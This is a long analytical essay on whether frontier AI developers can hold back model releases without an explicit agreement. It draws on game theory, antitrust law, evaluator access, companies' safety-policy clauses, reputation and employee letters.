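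Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already have a commercial partnership. A rival might reasonably give less weight to reassurance from Accenture than from METR.

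Charnock and colleagues would send the most sensitive information to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. That protects trade secrets, but rivals learn nothing from it, so it doesn't shorten the lag that matters for restraint. An evaluator could inform rivals and still protect those secrets by publishing only a short conclusion, such as whether a company has an internal model well beyond its public one.

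Reviews like METR's are also slow. METR's first risk assessment covered February and March 2026 and appeared on 19 May, so its information was between seven and fifteen weeks old. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the next exercise for August to October. A developer that began a secret push in April would have avoided this kind of review until August at the earliest. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice within days, but rivals would still have to wait for them to publish. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that reporting standards are not settled.

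Better monitoring would also reduce false alarms. In the example of secret sales, suppose evaluators cut the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 2% and still caught 80% of breaches. Breakdowns lasting three cycles would then be enough to deter cheating. They would take up about 6% of cycles instead of 29%, and the value of restraint would rise from 90.5 to 98.1.

But openness can backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. That response is meant to punish, and so deter, secret racing, but if the company had an innocent reason for the shift, its competitors would be starting a race by mistake. An evaluator's judgement of what the company is doing with its computing power is therefore more useful than a raw figure for the amount.

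Monitoring one company also leaves its rivals tempted to race. If evaluators reveal Anthropic's progress quickly, its rivals have less reason to fear a surprise release from Anthropic, but they can still prepare one themselves. In the lag example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm whose progress stays hidden for 0.8 units of time gains by racing, no matter how quickly it can see what its rival is doing.

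## Finding a rule to follow without an agreement

Even two developers who prefer to wait, and who can see everything the other does, may disagree about what counts as waiting. Suppose A gives its new model to 50 banks so that they can repair their software. A believes it is still holding back, but B believes A has released the model. If B then releases its own model, restraint ends although neither developer meant to break it. An unclear rule therefore causes the same breakdowns as a false alarm, and embedded evaluators can't prevent them.

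Without an agreement, each developer has to guess which rule the others are following, knowing that they are guessing too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no plan and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, but each person expects the other to think of it. An answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it is called a focal point, and a rule about releases can be one too.

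### What makes a rule usable

Developers have to notice the rule without anyone pointing it out, so it helps if the rule is simple or already well known. It should also be coarse, separating a few plainly different kinds of conduct. In Schelling's example of poison gas, two armies can understand "no gas" without speaking, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A coarse rule also makes it harder to go slightly past the line and deny it.

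Rivals must be able to observe whether a developer is keeping to the rule. Firms in different positions must also find the rule tolerable, because restraint depends on whichever developer has the weakest reason to wait. A leader will resist a rule that lets everyone else catch up, and a follower will resist one that keeps it behind.

### Four candidate rules

One option is to hold back any model that reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability described in advance. This idea is easy to notice because twelve developers have published policies for managing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But developers set different thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one sign of "Critical" self-improvement is a model that delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In Anthropic's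 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the comparable threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model that tripled the speed of research might therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Thresholds are also hard to observe, because each developer tests its own models and interprets the results. Crossing one doesn't necessarily delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Rivals can't easily converge on a threshold if the developer that set it may change it when a model comes close, even if the new threshold is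 stricter.

A rule of releasing only to vetted users does better. It is coarse, because the public either can or can't buy the model, and anyone can check by trying. Developers can also tolerate it more easily than a complete halt, since they still earn something. If restricted releases raised each developer's profit from joint restraint from 10 to 11 in the running example, the discount factor needed to sustain that restraint would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The rule's weakness is that "vetted" is vague, so a developer could go from 50 approved customers to 50,000 without any single step looking like a breach. Several releases in 2026 were limited to vetted users.

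With a fixed delay, every developer would wait, say, 90 days between finishing a model and releasing it. Round numbers are natural focal points. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An equal delay also preserves the order in which developers finish, which suits the leader. But rivals can't see when a model is finished, so the delay would have to start from a public event, such as an announcement. And 90 days is nearly twice the median time that a leading model has recently kept first place, so a developer might release a model that was already out of date.

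A fixed period does not solve the incentive problem either. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. The letter offered a clear rule and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

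The remaining candidate is "match the frontier but do not advance it". A developer may release a model as good as the best one available, but no better. The rule appeals to followers, who can catch up, but it requires the leader to stop releasing better models. It also depends on everyone being able to tell which model is best. Suppose two models are on the market and a developer is considering releasing a third.

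| | Programming test | Biology test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model Y | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| New model | 78 | 68 | 73 |

The new model sets no record on either test but has the best average, so its developer can claim to be matching the frontier while a rival claims that the developer has advanced it. Changing how much each test counts doesn't settle the dispute, because the new model comes first if programming counts for between 20% and 80% of the total. With dozens of tests, almost any strong model would lead on some reasonable combination. The rule also doesn't cover a model that equals the best one at half the price. And developers who each overshoot slightly, in good faith, could push the frontier forward while all believing they had kept to the rule.

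Of the four, restricted release is the most promising, mainly because outsiders can check it without access to the company.

### OpenAI's attempt with GPT-2

OpenAI tried to establish a norm of this kind in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it withheld the full version, the training data and the training code, and published only a version about one twelfth of the size. It described the decision as an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should publish. It released larger versions in May and August.

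Other groups could build GPT-2 themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that two organisations, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had adopted similar staged releases. Days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that a public model would help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

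The norm was easy to notice and follow, and several groups followed it although nobody could punish them for ignoring it. But it had no clear rule for a group that had built its own copy, and once one group broke the norm, further withholding was nearly pointless. The threat of retaliation also meant little to two researchers who had no sales to lose.

In 2020, OpenAI gave only approved users access to its next model, GPT-3, and never let them download it. Restricting access made business sense as well as being cautious, so it doesn't show that the norm had become established. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, helped found a group that built open alternatives to GPT-3.

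### Evidence from prices

Economists have better evidence on whether a focal point can help rivals hold back. In the 1980s, many American states capped the interest rates on credit cards, often at 18%. A bank charging exactly 18% might have been colluding tacitly, or it might have wanted to charge more and been unable to. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango separated these explanations statistically in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003). They found that in the early 1980s banks often colluded at ceilings that were too high to constrain them, because a limit meant to protect customers gave the banks a common price to settle on. This collusion had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national and more banks competed for the same customers.

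A firm can also create a focal point. *Learning to Coordinate* (David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, 2019) describes how BP did this in the petrol market in Perth, Australia. BP, the market leader, experimented with prices until its rivals learned to follow a regular weekly pattern, which raised profit margins. The transition took about three years, even though every station's prices were public. AI developers release models far less often than petrol stations change prices, so they would have little opportunity to learn this way.

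In a 2011 laboratory experiment, however, Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller found no sign that price ceilings encouraged collusion, even though they had designed the experiment to give the ceilings a good chance of doing so. The credit-card result shows only that a focal point can help in some markets, so publishing one may not produce restraint. Developers can learn from a rule which equilibrium to expect, but they will ignore it if they still gain more by releasing alone than by waiting.

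### Matching clauses

Some developers have published a matching clause, a statement that they may relax their safeguards or restraint if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Such a clause can lead to an earlier release, because a developer that needs fewer safeguards has less to finish beforehand.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

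Anthropic's policy instead lists situations in which the company promises to delay. Until February 2026, the policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Otherwise, it makes no promise to delay on account of its competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept an appendix on competitors.

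Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also uses capability thresholds. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's on how far its own protections could fall if they did not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, finds that the current framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A rival would therefore struggle to predict Google's response to a breach.

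### How a clause can deter and how it can license

Shops make a similar promise when they offer to match any competitor's lower price. The economist Steven Salop argued in 1986 that such promises can keep prices high, even though they sound competitive. A competitor that cuts its price wins no customers if everyone else matches the cut at once, so it has no reason to cut. In the running example, if B responded instantly, A would be choosing between 10 for waiting and 6 for releasing.

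A clause in a safety policy cannot work that fast. A customer can prove a lower price with an advertisement, whereas OpenAI would have to investigate a rival's safeguards and then show that its own remained better. The more carefully it did so, the longer the rival would keep its lead. Matching a dangerous release could also harm the public, which matching a price does not. OpenAI's condition that its response must not add much risk helps, because it allows a response mainly where a second release adds little danger. Those are also the cases where the threat to release is most credible.

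The same clause can also give a developer an excuse to defect. A developer that wants to release has a commercial interest in judging a rival's safeguards inadequate, and without the clause it might have hesitated to depart from its own policy. The danger grows with the number of competitors. If each of four rivals independently has a 5% chance per cycle of releasing without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19%, and that one release could give every other developer grounds to invoke the clause. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that organisations exchange their "if-then" responses in advance, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. That would make a misunderstanding less likely, though a detailed exchange between competitors could also look like an agreement.

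Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the opposite strength, because it rewards them for being careful. Its weakness is that it depends on all of them being careful. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals lead the market, and a rival that meets the standard thinks each of the other three has a 90% chance of meeting it too. The chance that all three do is only 73%. That is too low for the earlier stag hunt with a shared danger of 7, where a developer needed to be at least 80% sure that its rival would wait.

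Whether Anthropic was right to drop its earlier promise depends on whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A believable promise to wait gives rivals a reason to wait in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they still gain by releasing. Anthropic's explanation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

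Anthropic's old promise may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy also warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic had still given the impression of binding itself.

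### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that merely watch and copy each other have not made such an agreement. In a 1993 case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court dismissed a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories. The companies had all stayed out, but each could have had its own reasons, and the plaintiffs had offered too little to suggest an agreement.

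Courts look for further evidence, called plus factors. One is that a firm did something that would have been against its own interest unless it knew its rivals would do the same. A developer that holds back a finished, profitable model closely fits that description. A genuine safety concern gives it an independent reason to wait, and it is legally safer if it can document that concern.

Public statements carry more legal risk than silence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent film distributors a letter that listed all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to each other, because they had taken part knowing that the plan needed joint action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even when nobody accepts an invitation to collude.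 In 2006, it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to offer its only rival an end to a price war.

A developer that says "we will wait until our model passes these tests" therefore takes less legal risk than one that says "we will wait if our competitors do". But the second statement is the one that would reassure a rival. Users in Florida and California have already sued over statements of this kind. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the users claim this reduced the value of their subscriptions, but that they do not object to the companies asking the government for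 regulation.

### Why an explicit pause is harder

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes an explicit scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are notified so that they can pause similar work. Developers resume only after investigating the danger and meeting safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose contracts require pauses, and a legal duty.

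Felstead finds little antitrust risk in the voluntary version, because each developer decides for itself. The agreement is much riskier. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are among them, and a joint pause could look like one. A shared auditor makes the arrangement easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. If a law required the pause, most of the antitrust risk would disappear.

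Safety may not be a defence even if a court is willing to weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause aimed at catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who buy nothing from the companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

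The law therefore favours tacit restraint over explicit restraint, regardless of which works better. A pause is more likely to last if developers commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish breaches, but as Felstead points out, those features also help to prove that an agreement exists.

### Whether to grant an exemption

In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The argument for a waiver is that legal uncertainty can deter even useful cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also reports that the law protecting some joint research ventures would only partly protect an agreement to slow down.

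Some opponents of an antitrust exemption think it is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

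These arguments are stronger for sharing information about dangers than for deciding together when to release. A 2014 government statement reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about cyberattacks, but according to Mondaq, it does not necessarily cover coordination on release timing or the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei's request for "conversations" is narrower.

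Other opponents think an exemption would do harm. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. This objection is harder to answer, since a pact that delays dangerous models would also protect profits from models already on sale. An exemption limited to specific dangers, with government supervision and an end date, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

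In mid-November 2026, it was still unclear whether a coordinated rollout needed special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking contributors that question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November. In July, the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) had noted that the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The voluntary White House accord that leading companies signed in September commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) mentions no shared rule on release dates among the commitments.

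The users' lawsuit was also continuing. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge in California had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies' public statements amounted to an agreement. Until a court decides that question, a developer that wants its rivals to know it will wait has a legal reason to tell them less than they need to know.

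## Weighing reputation

A developer may hold back a model because the developer is committed to restraint or because waiting happens to suit it. Rivals can't see which reason applies, so they judge by the developer's conduct. The developer's reputation is their estimate of the chance that it is committed.

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A is committed, meaning that A will wait as long as B does. An uncommitted A would wait in half of all cycles. If A waits once, B's estimate rises to 33%, and if A waits three times, it rises to 67%. If A releases even once while B is waiting, the estimate falls to zero.

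Waiting improves A's reputation only when an uncommitted developer might have released. If A's model isn't ready, or a government has ordered A to wait, B learns nothing about A's commitment. Restraint is therefore most convincing when it is expensive. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back an early Claude in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race, and that this was "very commercially expensive". If that was the reason, the delay is good evidence of commitment, but rivals can't confirm the reason from Amodei's statement alone.

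### How a small doubt can sustain restraint

When both developers know which cycle will be the last, backward induction leads them to release in every cycle. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about one player can reverse this result.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is committed to tit-for-tat, which means waiting in the first cycle and then copying B's previous move. Otherwise, A maximises its profit. There are 100 cycles left, and neither developer discounts future profits.

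B can wait until A first releases, then release in every cycle after that. If A is committed, B earns 10 per cycle instead of 6, or 400 more in total than if both always released. If A is uncommitted, B loses at most 4, in the cycle when A first releases. B's expected gain is about 36, even though A is probably uncommitted.

An uncommitted A can work this out too. If it releases while B is waiting, it gains 6 immediately but shows B that it is uncommitted, and both then release until the end. If it waits, B remains unsure and keeps waiting. A therefore imitates a committed developer until so few cycles remain that it would gain more by releasing.

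Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of cycles in which anyone releases has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt, but not on the length of the game. If we ignore equilibria that the players could improve on together, their formula implies that neither developer in the running example releases while more than 3 + 9/*q* cycles remain, where *q* is the initial chance that A is committed. If *q* is 10%, that is 93 cycles, or about 25 years at 14 weeks per cycle.

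A guarantee that excludes the last 25 years is no use to AI developers. But the formula is very cautious. In one of the paper's examples, it allows for releases in the last ten cycles, although the players should release only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

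The doubt can even be indirect. B may know that A is uncommitted, but if A doesn't know that B knows, A still has a reason to appear committed, which gives B a reason to play along.

Few companies would commit themselves to tit-for-tat regardless of profit, so a second version of the model fits AI developers better. In this version, each player sees a small chance that the other would rather wait together than release alone, as in a stag hunt. Both may then wait until the last few cycles, but they may also release in every cycle, because each waits only if it expects the other to. For waiting to be possible, each player must also be unsure of the other's preference. If everyone knows that A would rather release alone, the only equilibrium is for both to release in every cycle, whatever A thinks of B. When Hassabis and Amodei said that they would prefer a joint pause, they gave their rivals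 some reason to think that they might rather wait together than release alone.

### Who is watching

Rivals are only one of the audiences that can reward or punish a developer.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Releases and public statements | Their own restraint |
| Staff | Internal models, tests and schedules | Their work and their silence |
| Customers | Products, prices and reported accidents | Their spending |
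| Investors | Accounts, plans and private assurances | Capital |
| Governments | Public conduct and whatever companies disclose to them | Permission, contracts and favourable rules |

Some of these audiences may punish restraint. A customer who wants the best model can leave a developer that waits, and an investor may see a delay as lost revenue. Pressure from investors is probably growing, since ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

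Governments can do more damage than anyone else to a developer they distrust. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that government concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer with a record of caution might persuade officials to intervene less, which would make that record commercially valuable.

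### Why vague pledges are weak

To isolate the effect of reputation, suppose rivals don't retaliate. Suppose also that A gains 6 now by releasing but loses a reputation worth 1.5 per cycle from the next cycle on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lost reputation is worth 1.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 13.5, which is more than the gain of 6, so A waits.

Now suppose A's pledge was so vague that there is only a 40% chance that people will judge the release a breach. The expected loss falls to 5.4, which is less than 6, so A releases. To deter A, the chance would have to be above 44%.

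The audience would also have to hold the release against A for at least six cycles, or about 19 months. If it forgave A after five, A would lose only 5.5, even if the breach were certain.

These figures use the full premium of 6. If rivals can respond within seven weeks, the premium falls to 1, and even the vague pledge is enough to make A wait. So reputation can sustain restraint on an ordinary release but may fail when a model offers an unusually large or lasting advantage.

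A vague pledge still appeals to the company that makes it, because people who interpret it generously may trust the company more, and the company can later deny having promised what they understood. A clear pledge would deter better but leaves the company less room to respond if circumstances change. A pledge that depends on what competitors do can also create antitrust risk.

### The dispute over Claude 3

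When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, critics accused it of breaking a commitment not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

In 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also explained that it had used the first Claude for safety research and had begun releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These statements expressed a preference and explained a past decision, but they set no rule for later releases.

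The evidence for a firmer promise comes from private conversations. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a similar impression. The post accepts that there was no hard public commitment.

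Anthropic then seemed to contradict such a promise in its announcement of Claude 3, which described the strongest model, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and claimed that it beat its peers on most common tests. One critic in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong discussion, thought the marketing directly contradicted the promise but was less sure that the model's capabilities did.

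An Anthropic employee replied there that colleagues had talked about being careful with releases, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". Another participant said a different employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the first employee disputed that account. Anthropic had still not clarified its position when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. This evidence is consistent with an honest misunderstanding, an intention that later changed, or a deliberately ambiguous assurance.

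To call the release a breach, an outsider had to believe both that Anthropic had made the promise and that Claude 3 had broken it. If outsiders had an independent 60% chance of accepting each claim, they would accept both 36% of the time. In the example above, that gives an expected loss of 4.9, again too little to deter a release worth 6.

The demonstrable consequences are small. Some critics became less willing to trust Anthropic's other promises. But many of them didn't object to the model itself, and most respondents to a poll cited in the LessWrong discussion did not think its release had increased the risk from AI. Customers do not appear to have punished the company either, since Menlo Ventures found that it had overtaken OpenAI among businesses by mid-2025. There seems to be no public record of an investor or employee leaving over the dispute, although people may have kept such decisions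 private.

### Whether pledges are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. If promises of restraint are cheap talk, rivals should learn little from them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep a promise to stay behind the frontier for long.

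A written promise may not last. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which set protections according to a model's risk, by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's May 2025 policy did not publicly define the fourth level, although the company was treating Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model. Anthropic's 2026 policy then dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause. Written promises still make a difference, because critics could quote the words that Anthropic had abandoned, which nobody could do in the Claude 3 dispute.

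A common reply to the cheap-talk objection is that employees will hold a company to its word. They know more than outsiders about what the company is doing, and its best researchers are hard to replace. If they would resign or protest over a broken promise, the company has a good reason to keep it.

#### The employee letter

In July 2026, employees of several leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories, with 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. By the next day there were 1,224. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

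The letter shows that concern about the pace of AI is common among staff, but it is poor evidence that they will hold their companies to promises. It mentions no company's pledge and contains no threat to stop work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause either. The letter also acknowledges that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and a company could later cite that pressure to excuse a release.

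Signing was fairly safe, too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei signed, that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing a letter that an employer supports is little evidence that an employee would defy that employer. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which may mean that some still saw a risk.

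The letter may do more to change what companies believe about each other. It shows every developer that senior people at its rivals also worry about moving too fast. In the second version of the 1982 model, that kind of two-sided doubt can sustain waiting. The letter has also reached politicians. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed it in August (Gottheimer, 2026). In September, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) wrote to the companies, asking them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

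#### Resignations

An employee usually gives up more by resigning than by signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his warning more credible, though NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still held OpenAI stock.

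Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but feared what growing pressure would lead to, so he was not enforcing a particular promise. Four days after the posts, Amodei called for slowing AI development. This doesn't show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind, because Amodei had already signed the employees' letter in July.

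Earlier resignations over safety at both companies also show that some employees will leave, but not that this delays releases. Staff who want to enforce a promise face their own stag hunt. One resignation barely affects a company with thousands of employees, while the person who resigns may give up a great deal. If all the Anthropic signatories left together, the company would lose about a tenth of its staff, but each would need to trust the others to go. If the most worried employees leave one at a time, those who remain may be less likely to object to the next release.

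#### Employees as witnesses

Employees may be more useful as witnesses. Suppose, in the earlier example, that they could confirm what the developer had promised and done, and that this raised the chance of people recognising a breach from 40% to 60%. The expected loss would rise from 5.4 to 8.1, and the developer would wait even if nobody resigned.

For this to work, employees must be free to speak. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. The promise must also be clear enough for employees to recognise a breach. In the Claude 3 dispute, people inside Anthropic reportedly disagreed about what the company had intended.

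## Working out how one release ends the restraint

One developer may keep its word to protect its reputation, but the restraint lasts only while every developer holds back. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to release. A developer that fears another will release first may release sooner itself, and that release can push the others to follow.

### More rivals, more doubt

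In the stag hunt with a shared danger of 7, a developer should wait only if it is at least 80% sure that its one rival will wait. With several rivals, it must be at least 80% sure that none of them will release. Suppose it is 95% sure that each rival will wait, and the rivals decide independently. With four rivals, the chance that none of them releases is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the developer waits. A fifth rival lowers the chance to 77%, so the developer releases, even though it trusts the first four as much as before.

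| Number of rivals | Chance that none releases, if each is 95% likely to wait | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 81% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 77% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 97.8% |

The risk also builds up over time. If the chance that all four rivals wait is 81% in every cycle, the first release comes after about 5.4 cycles on average, or 17 months if a cycle lasts 14 weeks.

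The table's weakest assumption is that rivals decide independently. Developers run similar tests on similar models and read the same research, so they will often reach the same decision. If all the rivals always decided alike, the chance that none released would stay at 95% however many there were. Their decisions are probably partly correlated, so the table understates the chance that no one in a large group releases.

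### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer wants to avoid a harmful release, one of them may misjudge the harm and go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The average estimate is usually close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and it determines whether anyone acts. This problem, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows.

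The running example fits their model. With a shared danger of 7, a developer that releases while its rivals wait gets 9 instead of 10, so releasing is a mistake that leaves it 1 worse off. Suppose each developer estimates this difference with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly see a gain from releasing 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five developers does is 58%. If the danger is harder to judge and the standard deviation is 3, that chance rises to 90%.

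Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but commercial developers also differ in how much they gain from a release and whose losses they count, so their willingness to release varies even more. The developer least worried about the danger or most hopeful about the profit therefore sets the pace.

A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to its rivals. Before releasing, it should ask what the release would be worth if every rival had judged the same question more pessimistically. In one example, good and bad projects are equally likely, and errors are as large as the typical differences in value between projects. Each of two agents should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. The correction suits tacit restraint because it needs no agreement, but it works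 only if rivals' waiting shows what they think of the release, and a rival may be waiting because its model isn't ready.

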